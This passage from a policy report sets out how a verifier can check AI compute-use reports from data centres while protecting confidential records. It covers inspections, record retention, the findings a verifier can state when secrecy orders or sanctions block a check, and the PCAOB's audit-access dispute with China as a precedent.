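Each holder sends the verifier only its own sum. The verifier adds 19.3 million and 88.8 million, drops the extra 100 million, and gets 8.1 million. Neither holder learns how much either host supplied. A host could still enter a false number, because the method doesn't check the inputs. The two hosts also need a shared way to identify the same customer.

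For personal data, the EDPB accepts splitting only if there is no evidence that the authorities in the different countries work together to obtain all the parts, which could rule out a pair of countries with close intelligence ties. It also requires that no single country have power over all the holders. Two holders that were subsidiaries of one American group could fail this condition. The hosts' original records would remain where they were, so splitting protects the verifier's side of the scheme much better than the hosts'.

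### Checking on site

The verifier can avoid holding sensitive records by sending someone to look at them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a representative who reads the data in a controlled room and can take away only what they remember. The company being checked watches for attempts to extract unnecessary information. An AI agent might eventually replace the representative and report only its conclusion.

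*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a yes-or-no answer reveals the least. Even a few kilobytes of output might reveal an algorithm or some training data. In the Frankfurt case, the inspector could report only whether the run had reached 10^25 FLOP. An order to the verifier would then obtain that answer and any notes.

Repeated questions can add up to a detailed disclosure. If the verifier could choose any threshold to ask about, ten yes-or-no answers could narrow the range of possible totals about a thousandfold. The parties should therefore agree on the questions before the visit.

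The verifier also gives up the chance to study the evidence later with better tools, and a sceptical government may not accept an answer it can't reproduce. A commitment can partly solve this, because the inspector could hash the log on the screen and compare the hash with the published value. A match would confirm that the host had shown the log it committed to, and a second inspector could repeat the check.

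### A jointly controlled cluster

Re-running part of a training run takes far more computing power than reading a log, and the verifier may not trust the host's machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes small clusters that both sides help protect. The verifier would supply, secure and operate the chips. The company under inspection would supervise how the cluster was used, and someone it trusted would watch the operators and confirm that their screens showed only what both sides had agreed. A bribed operator could still leak the model, but companies already take that risk in their own data centres.

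The chips may also be a problem, because a fair test may need the same type of chip that the developer used, and that type could contain a hidden flaw. The developer could convert its code to run on hardware that the verifier trusts. Another option is to simulate the suspect chip in software, but one expert estimated that this takes around 10,000 times as much computing, which makes it practical only for very small tests.

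The cluster's location would decide which state could demand its contents. If it were in Germany, an EU authority might be satisfied, but an American developer could worry about German orders. A site in a third country would need an agreement that protected the material, perhaps like the one behind a data embassy. If an employee of the American parent had administrator access, a US order might still reach the cluster. Erasing it after each check would limit what a later order could obtain. Scher and Thiergart call building a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order". Nobody has published a legal design for such a site, so these points are inferences.

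### The auditor's own exposure

Moving records away from the host makes whoever receives them a target for legal demands. If the verifier is a government authority, state immunity usually makes it hard for a foreign court to order it to produce documents. A treaty body can get similar protection from its founding agreement. A 1946 convention, for example, makes the United Nations' archives inviolable wherever they are located.

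A private auditor is usually easier to compel. Professional secrecy may stop it from volunteering information but often doesn't protect it against a court. In a 1984 tax case, the US Supreme Court refused to shield an accounting firm's working papers from a government summons.

The EDPB treats a foreign recipient covered by professional secrecy as safe only if local law exempts it from the kind of access at issue. The exemption must cover the recipient's passwords and keys as well as its files, and the recipient can't use a supplier that would give the authorities another way to get the data. An auditor in Berlin with strong legal protection could fail this last condition by storing its notes with a cloud company that must obey US orders.

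The verifier should therefore list the auditor's parent companies, affiliates, suppliers and staff in the exposure register, as it does for the host. Its contract could require the auditor to disclose which laws might force it to hand over the file, but can't stop a foreign state from using those laws. The auditor could keep hashes, test results and a description of its method, and leave the readable logs at the host. Another auditor would then need the host's help to check the work.

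### Keeping records or deleting them

The main reason to keep fuller records, given by Heim and colleagues, is that if an AI system causes harm years after its training, investigators may need to find out who built it and where. A developer that broke the law is unlikely to have kept good records of its own. Old logs could also help if a whistleblower came forward late.

Deletion protects people from demands that nobody expected when the host made the record. A foreign state might take no interest in a customer this year and impose sanctions on it the next. Training data and prompts can include medical records or state secrets, and some AI companies already let customers opt out of having their data kept. Saving money is a weak argument for deletion, because *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that storing usage data adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it with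 a large model.

The two sides are partly arguing about different records. The hourly log is small, and an investigator would badly need it after an incident, so there is a good case for keeping it for years if the host can't read the old entries. Prompts and training data reveal far more, and most are of little use once the verifier has finished its checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests keeping such data perhaps only for days, especially if the checks find no discrepancies.

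*IMMACULATE* (2026) shows how short retention can work in a related audit, which tests whether an AI service is running the model it promised. The service stores about one kilobyte of data for each token and can delete it after a set period if nobody requests an audit. Auditors identify themselves only after receiving an answer, so the service can't tailor the answer to the audit.

The host should commit to its records first, and the verifier should then choose a random sample for it to keep before any are deleted, because a commitment to a deleted record proves nothing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns against letting the host pick the sample by a rule based on the hashes, since the host could make tiny changes to a record until the rule gave the result it wanted. Choosing the sample while the work is still running is also risky, because the host might change what it does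 in response.

For the Frankfurt host, a schedule might look like this. The periods are only illustrations.

| Record | Who keeps it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Host | As long as tax law requires |
| Published commitments | Verifier | Permanently |
| Hourly log | Host, in readable form | Two months |
| The same log, locked with an outside key | Host | Five years |
| Sampled training data and checkpoints | Developer | Until the verifier finishes its check |
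| Unsampled prompts and network data | Host or customer | A few days after sampling |

Deletion has to be automatic and include backups. Once the host receives an order to preserve a record, destroying it could be a crime, even if it was due for deletion. If the order is secret, the host may have to keep a copy without telling the verifier. An inspector can confirm that the main system no longer holds the record, but can't prove that no copy exists elsewhere.

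## Stating a finding when a legal order blocks the check

A foreign order can stop a check halfway through, or expose the host's records without anyone in the data centre noticing, but the verifier still has to write a finding. Under international auditing standards, accountants can give four kinds of opinion on a company's accounts, and these adapt fairly easily to compute-use reports. No known scheme uses them this way, so the version below is an inference.

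| Finding | When to use it | Closest opinion in a financial audit |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within a stated error | Independent evidence supports the claim, and the remaining error is too small to change the answer | Unmodified, or "clean" |
| Contradicted | Reliable evidence conflicts with the claim by more than the error | Adverse |
| Partly verified, with a scope limitation | Evidence supports part of the claim, and the verifier names the part it could not examine and the reason | Qualified |
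| Not verifiable | The missing evidence could change the answer, and nothing else fills the gap | Disclaimer of opinion |

The verifier should give separate findings on the number of chips, the compute used by a training run and the confidentiality of the records, because an order may affect only one of these claims.

A legal order doesn't invalidate evidence the verifier already has. If inspectors count 11,000 chips where the host declared 10,000, the finding on the inventory is "contradicted", even if a foreign authority then keeps them from seeing the logs.

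### A secret order has disclosed the records

Suppose a secret US order makes the Frankfurt host's American parent hand over its copy of the allocation log for June. The host still files its report on time, and the log matches the commitment the host published on 1 July.

The verifier can still check the figures. Suppose it has again confirmed the declared hours to within 5%, and repeated training segments put utilisation at no more than 42%. The training run's total is then at most about 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the verifier marks the claim that the run stayed below the EU threshold as "confirmed".

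The verifier cannot confirm that only entitled people saw the records. It could look for unusual exports from the billing system, but a copy made in the United States would leave no trace there. It can accurately report only that it found no sign of disclosure and could not rule out disclosure under a secrecy order.

Asking the host whether it has received a secret demand doesn't help much. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a US agency has secretly demanded the records, and a 20% chance that the Frankfurt staff would know of such a demand. They decline to comment if they know of a demand and answer "no" otherwise. A "no" then lowers the chance of a demand only from 10% to about 8%.

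Under these assumptions, declining to comment would reveal the order. A careful host will therefore decline whether or not it has received an order, and its silence will leave the chance that it has received one at 10%.

### "No order received" statements

Some companies have tried to get around secrecy orders by regularly publishing a statement, often called a warrant canary, that they have received none. If an order arrives, the company stops publishing the statement, and readers can infer that it may have received one.

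The online forum Reddit stated in early 2015 that it had never received a national security letter or an order from the US surveillance court. Its next annual report, in 2016, left the statement out. When asked why, its chief executive wrote that he had been advised not to say anything one way or the other. Readers could suspect that Reddit had received an order, but they couldn't tell what kind, how many users it affected or whether the company's lawyers had just become more cautious.

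The law limits these statements, and a court might treat a deliberate omission as a disclosure. No US court is known to have decided whether the government could force a company to keep publishing a statement that had become false. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld the government's power to stop Twitter from publishing exact figures on national-security demands instead of the permitted ranges. Australia goes further for warrants used to find journalists' sources, making it a crime to disclose either that one exists or that none does.

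For compute-use reports, a statement is useful only if the parent company signs it too, because the Frankfurt managers can honestly sign every month while the parent complies with an order. The statement should also name bills and allocation logs. Otherwise, a host that received a demand for those records could truthfully deny receiving demands for customer *content*. If a statement is missing, the verifier should ask why and assume that the records may have leaked, but it has no new reason to doubt the compute figures.

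### Contractual duties to notify

A treaty body or private auditor could instead require the host, by contract, to report any foreign demand for usage records. Such clauses normally make an exception where the law forbids notice, which removes much of their value. In a 2016 lawsuit, Microsoft said that 2,576 of the 5,624 federal demands it had received over 18 months came with secrecy orders, and that 1,752 of those orders had no end date.

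Leaving the exception out of the contract wouldn't solve the problem. The host would have to break either the contract or the law, and it would probably pay damages rather than risk a criminal charge. A US court would be unlikely to lift a secrecy order just because the host had promised someone else that it would disclose the order.

A notice clause can still oblige the host to challenge an unusually broad secrecy order, ask the court for permission to tell the verifier, and give notice within days of the order's expiry. After Microsoft's lawsuit, the US Justice Department told prosecutors in 2017 to seek secrecy for a year or less in most cases. A verifier might therefore eventually learn about a demand and correct an earlier finding on confidentiality. It should say in advance that it may make such corrections.

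### The proposed EU duties

Under Article 23 of the European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, a host with a recognised sovereignty level would have to tell its auditor and the national authority as soon as possible if it learned of any information or material change that "may affect" its audit opinion or recognition. This duty concerns the host's sovereignty certificate, but a compute verifier could benefit if the authority passed the information on.

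Suppose the Frankfurt host obtained level 2 by showing that its American parent couldn't access customer data. A secret US order then forces the parent to access it. This would affect the audit opinion, so Article 23 would require notice while the US order forbade it. Article 23 contains no exception for foreign secrecy orders.

The duty applies only "on becoming aware", so the host might avoid the conflict because the German company may not know about an order to its parent. The authority would then receive no notice when it most needed it. If the German managers did know, they could face fines in Europe for keeping quiet. The proposal lets national authorities consider mitigating factors when they set penalties, and these could presumably include a foreign secrecy order. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring the parent to give notice as well, but that would only move the conflict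 to the parent.

Article 20 creates less of a conflict. It requires the host to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and to answer its questions. If the auditor still can't examine something, or can't reach an opinion, its report must explain the circumstances and reasons. This is essentially a scope limitation, and it adds a third outcome to the proposal's "positive" and "negative" opinions.

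The auditor can explain a gap in its checks without revealing a secret order, or even knowing about one. It could write that the host withheld its billing system's export records for June and gave no reason. A reader may suspect an order, but the auditor has reported only what it saw.

### A foreign authority forbids the host to hand over raw logs

Suppose a US agency openly forbids the American parent and its subsidiaries from giving their raw allocation logs to the EU authority. No known order has blocked a check of a compute-use report in this way. The closest existing rule is probably China's ban on giving locally stored data to foreign law-enforcement bodies without government approval.

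The verifier can see the host's refusal and, if the host may share it, the order. It should start with the order's wording. An order against transferring files may still allow an inspector to read them in Frankfurt, or allow the host to supply totals or files with customers' names removed. The host can also ask the agency for permission to do any of these.

If the agency refuses, a good deal of evidence is still available. Inspectors can count the chips, and the verifier can still take readings from its own power meters. The developer can provide its invoices and checkpoints, unless the order binds it too. As Scher and Thiergart point out, physical access can often substitute for more technical verification methods.

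How much this evidence proves depends on how many hours it covers. Assume that inspectors have confirmed the 10,000 chips and found no others, and that repeated segments show a utilisation of at most 42%. Without the logs, any hour that the verifier can't account for might have gone into the training run:

| What the verifier can confirm | Most chip-hours the run could have used | Highest possible total |
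|---|---|---|
| The chip count only | 7.2 million | 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Also all but 0.1 million of the idle hours | 6.8 million | 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Also all but 0.2 million of the inference hours | 6.4 million | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

With only the chip count, the verifier can't say whether the run passed the threshold, so that claim is not verifiable. If its meters also confirm most of the idle and inference hours, it can conclude that the run stayed below 10^25 FLOP without ever seeing a log. It still couldn't confirm which customer used the inference hours. The finding could read:

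> We examined the host's compute-use report for June. We counted 10,000 chips and found no others at the site. Power readings and repeated training segments show that the declared training run used no more than 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. We could not examine the hourly allocation log because an order from [authority], dated [date], forbids the host from giving it to us. We have read the order. The host asked for permission to show us the log on site, and [authority] refused. We therefore make no finding on which customers used the remaining hours. We do not treat the missing log as evidence that the report is false.

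If the verifier hasn't read the order, the text should attribute the explanation to the host ("the host told us that an order forbids it"). Otherwise, the finding would present the explanation as verified when nobody had checked it.

### An order ends cooperation midway

For the last case, suppose a treaty body is checking the June report when the United States announces sanctions against the body, effective at midnight on 15 June. The American parent tells its Frankfurt staff to stop working with the inspectors, who lose access to the building, the logs and the meters inside.

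The sanctions are public, so the verifier knows why cooperation stopped. It also has good evidence for half the month, covering 3.6 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours. A host that commits to its log daily would already have published 15 values for June that it can't later change, but one that commits monthly wouldn't have published any. This is a good reason to require daily commitments.

For the rest of June, the verifier has to rely on people and records outside the host's control. The local grid operator may know how much electricity the site used, and former staff may agree to talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists satellite images and open-source information as weaker supplements. A developer that can still cooperate could provide later checkpoints for the declared run, but not evidence about the host's other customers.

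These sources could support a rough conclusion. If the site drew almost no power after 15 June, little training can have happened there, although the customer might have moved to another host. If power use stayed normal, the verifier is left with an upper limit. At peak speed, 10,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 15 days, enough to pass the threshold without counting the first half of the month. A finding for a month with normal power use might read:

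> For 1 to 15 June, we confirmed the host's declared chip-hours to within 5%. The host stopped cooperating on 16 June, after [state] imposed sanctions on this body, and we have had no access to the site or its records since then. Electricity records show that the site continued to operate. We cannot verify the host's figures for 16 to 30 June, so we cannot say whether the training run passed 10^25 FLOP during the month. We have no evidence that the host sought the sanctions or that its figures are false.

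The dates let a later verifier resume the work if the sanctions end. They also stop the host from presenting half a month of confirmed figures as approval of the whole report.

### When refusal should count against the host

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests two ways to handle a party that refuses to cooperate. The verifier can presume that the party is hiding a substantive violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement can make the refusal itself a procedural violation. The second approach is usually fairer when a foreign order might have caused the refusal, because the verifier doesn't have to guess what the missing records contain.

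A stronger presumption is reasonable when inspectors have other evidence besides a refusal of access, as they did in North Korea's case. In 1993, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement after the country refused access to two sites. The agency's inspectors already had nuclear samples that didn't match North Korea's declaration.

For a compute-use report, a refusal should count against the host in these situations:

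- The host doesn't identify an order or law, and nothing suggests that secrecy prevents it from doing so.
- The order covers less than the host is withholding. For example, it forbids the transfer of logs, but the host also keeps inspectors from counting chips.
- The host turns down an alternative that the order allows, such as reading the log on site.
- The host asked for the order, or moved its records to another country so that one would apply.
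- Other evidence already conflicts with the report, and the missing records are the ones that could resolve the conflict.

A host under a secrecy order may be unable to defend itself on the first point. The verifier then can't tell an honest host from one using secrecy as an excuse, so "not verifiable" is the right finding.

If a neutral finding never had consequences, a state could protect a company's violation just by issuing an order that blocks the check. A scheme can attach consequences to the lack of access without accusing the host of lying. For instance, an export authority might stop approving chips for any site it hasn't been able to check for a year. The United States has used this approach in a long dispute with China over auditors.

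### The dispute over audit inspections in China

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions. For over a decade, it couldn't fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, even though they audited many companies that sold shares to Americans.

According to the law firm Davis Polk, Chinese law generally prohibits foreign securities regulators from carrying out inspections in China without the government's approval. It also prohibits anyone from giving foreigners documents about capital-markets activities without approval. The Accountant adds that companies must keep records of transactions within China inside the country. An audit firm could therefore be unable to satisfy both its Chinese and American regulators.

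The two countries first tried to negotiate. In July 2011, the Journal of Accountancy quoted the PCAOB's chairman calling a meeting the start of "accelerated efforts" towards a solution. The sides also tentatively agreed to observe each other's inspections to build trust, but the negotiations did not produce full access.

The dispute became more urgent in April 2020, when the Nasdaq-listed coffee chain Luckin admitted to inflating its sales by about 2.2 billion yuan ($310 million). In an interview reported in Caixin's *China Never Barred Companies From Handing Over Audit Working Papers to U.S* (2020), China's top securities regulator, Yi Huiman, denied that China had ever stopped companies from giving audit papers to overseas regulators.

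The American account was that China attached unacceptable conditions. *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021) quotes the PCAOB's finding that Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing the papers before its inspectors could see them, and would allow access only under a cooperative agreement. The PCAOB had made such agreements with more than 20 other authorities, some with similar legal requirements, and said China's positions had prevented one there. Both accounts could be literally true, since a state can permit disclosure in principle and still control what inspectors see.

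### The delisting law and the 2022 agreement

In December 2020, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Its test is whether the PCAOB is unable to inspect an auditor completely "because of a position taken by an authority in the foreign jurisdiction", as quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Rick Scott (2025). If that remained true for three years in a row, companies using the affected auditors would lose access to US trading, without anyone having to show that their accounts were false.

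In December 2021, the PCAOB determined that it lacked complete access to audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. It reported that 15 of these firms had signed audit reports for 191 public companies, worth about $1.9 trillion, over the previous 13 months. The SEC, the US securities regulator, then identified more than 170 companies at risk. It also had to make them disclose Chinese government control and influence in their annual reports, as Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms* explains.

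China and the United States signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. PCAOB's *China Agreement* (2022) lists three main terms:

- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Its staff can see complete audit papers, with nothing removed, and keep information they need.
- They can interview and take testimony from everyone involved in an audit.

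The PCAOB then tested whether China would keep its promises. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC Hong Kong. According to the PCAOB (2022), the inspectors deliberately chose types of audits that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. They added more audits after work began, one because of information they received on the first day. They also asked for documents in two batches to see whether the authorities would meet both deadlines.

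Chinese authorities supplied everything on time and without redactions, and arranged for the witnesses to appear. On 15 December 2022, the PCAOB withdrew its findings against China and Hong Kong, but it can issue new ones whenever it loses access. Congress later shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

Once the PCAOB gained access, it found serious deficiencies in all four of the audits it reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong (PCAOB, 2023). In each of those seven, inspectors believed the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The deficiencies didn't mean the companies' accounts were false, and the PCAOB said the results resembled those of first inspections elsewhere. In November 2023, it fined three China-based firms and four people a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*.

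The agreement still operates, but some American officials doubt that it works as well as it appears to. Two Republican lawmakers, John Moolenaar and Rick Scott, argued in 2025 that it leaves investors exposed because Chinese law treats important business information as state secrets (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Scott Demand Answers from SEC and PCAOB*). In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins said that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*).

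Enforcement has also continued. *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January* (Ho, 2026) reports that the PCAOB revoked a small Hong Kong firm's registration in July 2026 over violations in six audits. In October, the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, went to China for the first time, observing inspections in Shanghai and meeting senior regulators in Beijing (*US top auditor visits China for inspections*, China Economic Review, 2026). There is no known new finding that China is blocking access.

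### What carries over to compute reports

The American law penalised a foreign government's obstruction without requiring proof that any company had lied. A compute-reporting scheme could do the same by making chip licences or market access depend on completed checks. More than nine years of talks had failed before the law passed, and an agreement followed within two years, which suggests that such pressure can work. The PCAOB credits the law for the agreement, and although it has an interest in saying so, the timing supports its claim.

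The same tests also apply to compute verification. A verifier should choose the data centres itself, include those a state would least like to show, and add some at short notice. An agreement that works only for sites the host picked has not been properly tested. The verifier should also track work that moves to subcontractors. In December 2025, the PCAOB sanctioned an American audit firm for violations that included failing to properly supervise an unregistered firm in China.

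Other parts of the precedent fit less well. The PCAOB inspects auditors' files on finished audits, and eight audits can reveal a lot about a firm's habits. But a compute verifier needs evidence about machines that are still running, and a sample of eight data centres could miss the one with an undeclared cluster. A two-year delay before penalties would also be much too long for a training run that takes a few months.

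Chinese authorities also handled the documents before transferring them to the PCAOB. That may be tolerable for audit papers on Chinese companies. If US authorities collected and passed on the Frankfurt host's logs in the same way, the verifier would get its evidence, but a foreign state would also get the customer's records.

Leverage may be the biggest difference. Chinese companies wanted access to American investors, and the United States could do without their listings. An EU authority would find it harder to exclude American cloud companies, because European businesses depend on them. A state that ran its own AI programme on its own chips might need nothing from the verifier.

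### Access agreements as a remedy

An agreement between states can remove a legal conflict that no host could resolve alone. It could give the EU authority the right to receive usage records from American-owned hosts, and a US authority similar rights in Europe. Securities Law Blog's *SEC Affirms PCAOB Rules Implementing The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2021) describes the minimum the PCAOB requires from any foreign regulator. The PCAOB must be able to inspect under its own law, choose what to examine, and have access to the staff and documents it considers relevant.

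An agreement on compute reports should also name bills, allocation logs and power readings, because existing agreements on data access often focus on content. The host should send records directly to the verifier, not through the other government. The states would also have to limit what the verifier could keep and share, or the agreement would create another route for leaks.

Each state could promise to exempt verification work from sanctions. US sanctions rules already exempt some official business of international organisations. The agreement could also require notice before a state withdrew and let inspectors finish the current reporting period. A state could still stop them, but it would be breaking a clear promise, and the verifier could report that.

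An agreement is a less promising remedy for secret orders to disclose records than for blocked logs and interrupted inspections. The state that imposes secrecy could agree to tell the verifier when it demands compute records, perhaps after a delay. But an intelligence agency seems unlikely to accept this for its most sensitive cases, and the verifier would have no good way to find out whether the agency had left any out.

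Scher and Thiergart expect verification to need substantial political will and some participation from the states under inspection. Countries that already share evidence might be a sensible place to start. In late 2025, the PCAOB signed new protocols with the audit regulators of Lithuania and Cyprus, which attracted far less attention than its agreement with China. Such agreements wouldn't settle the hardest rivalry, but they could establish standard terms and give inspectors practice before a serious dispute.
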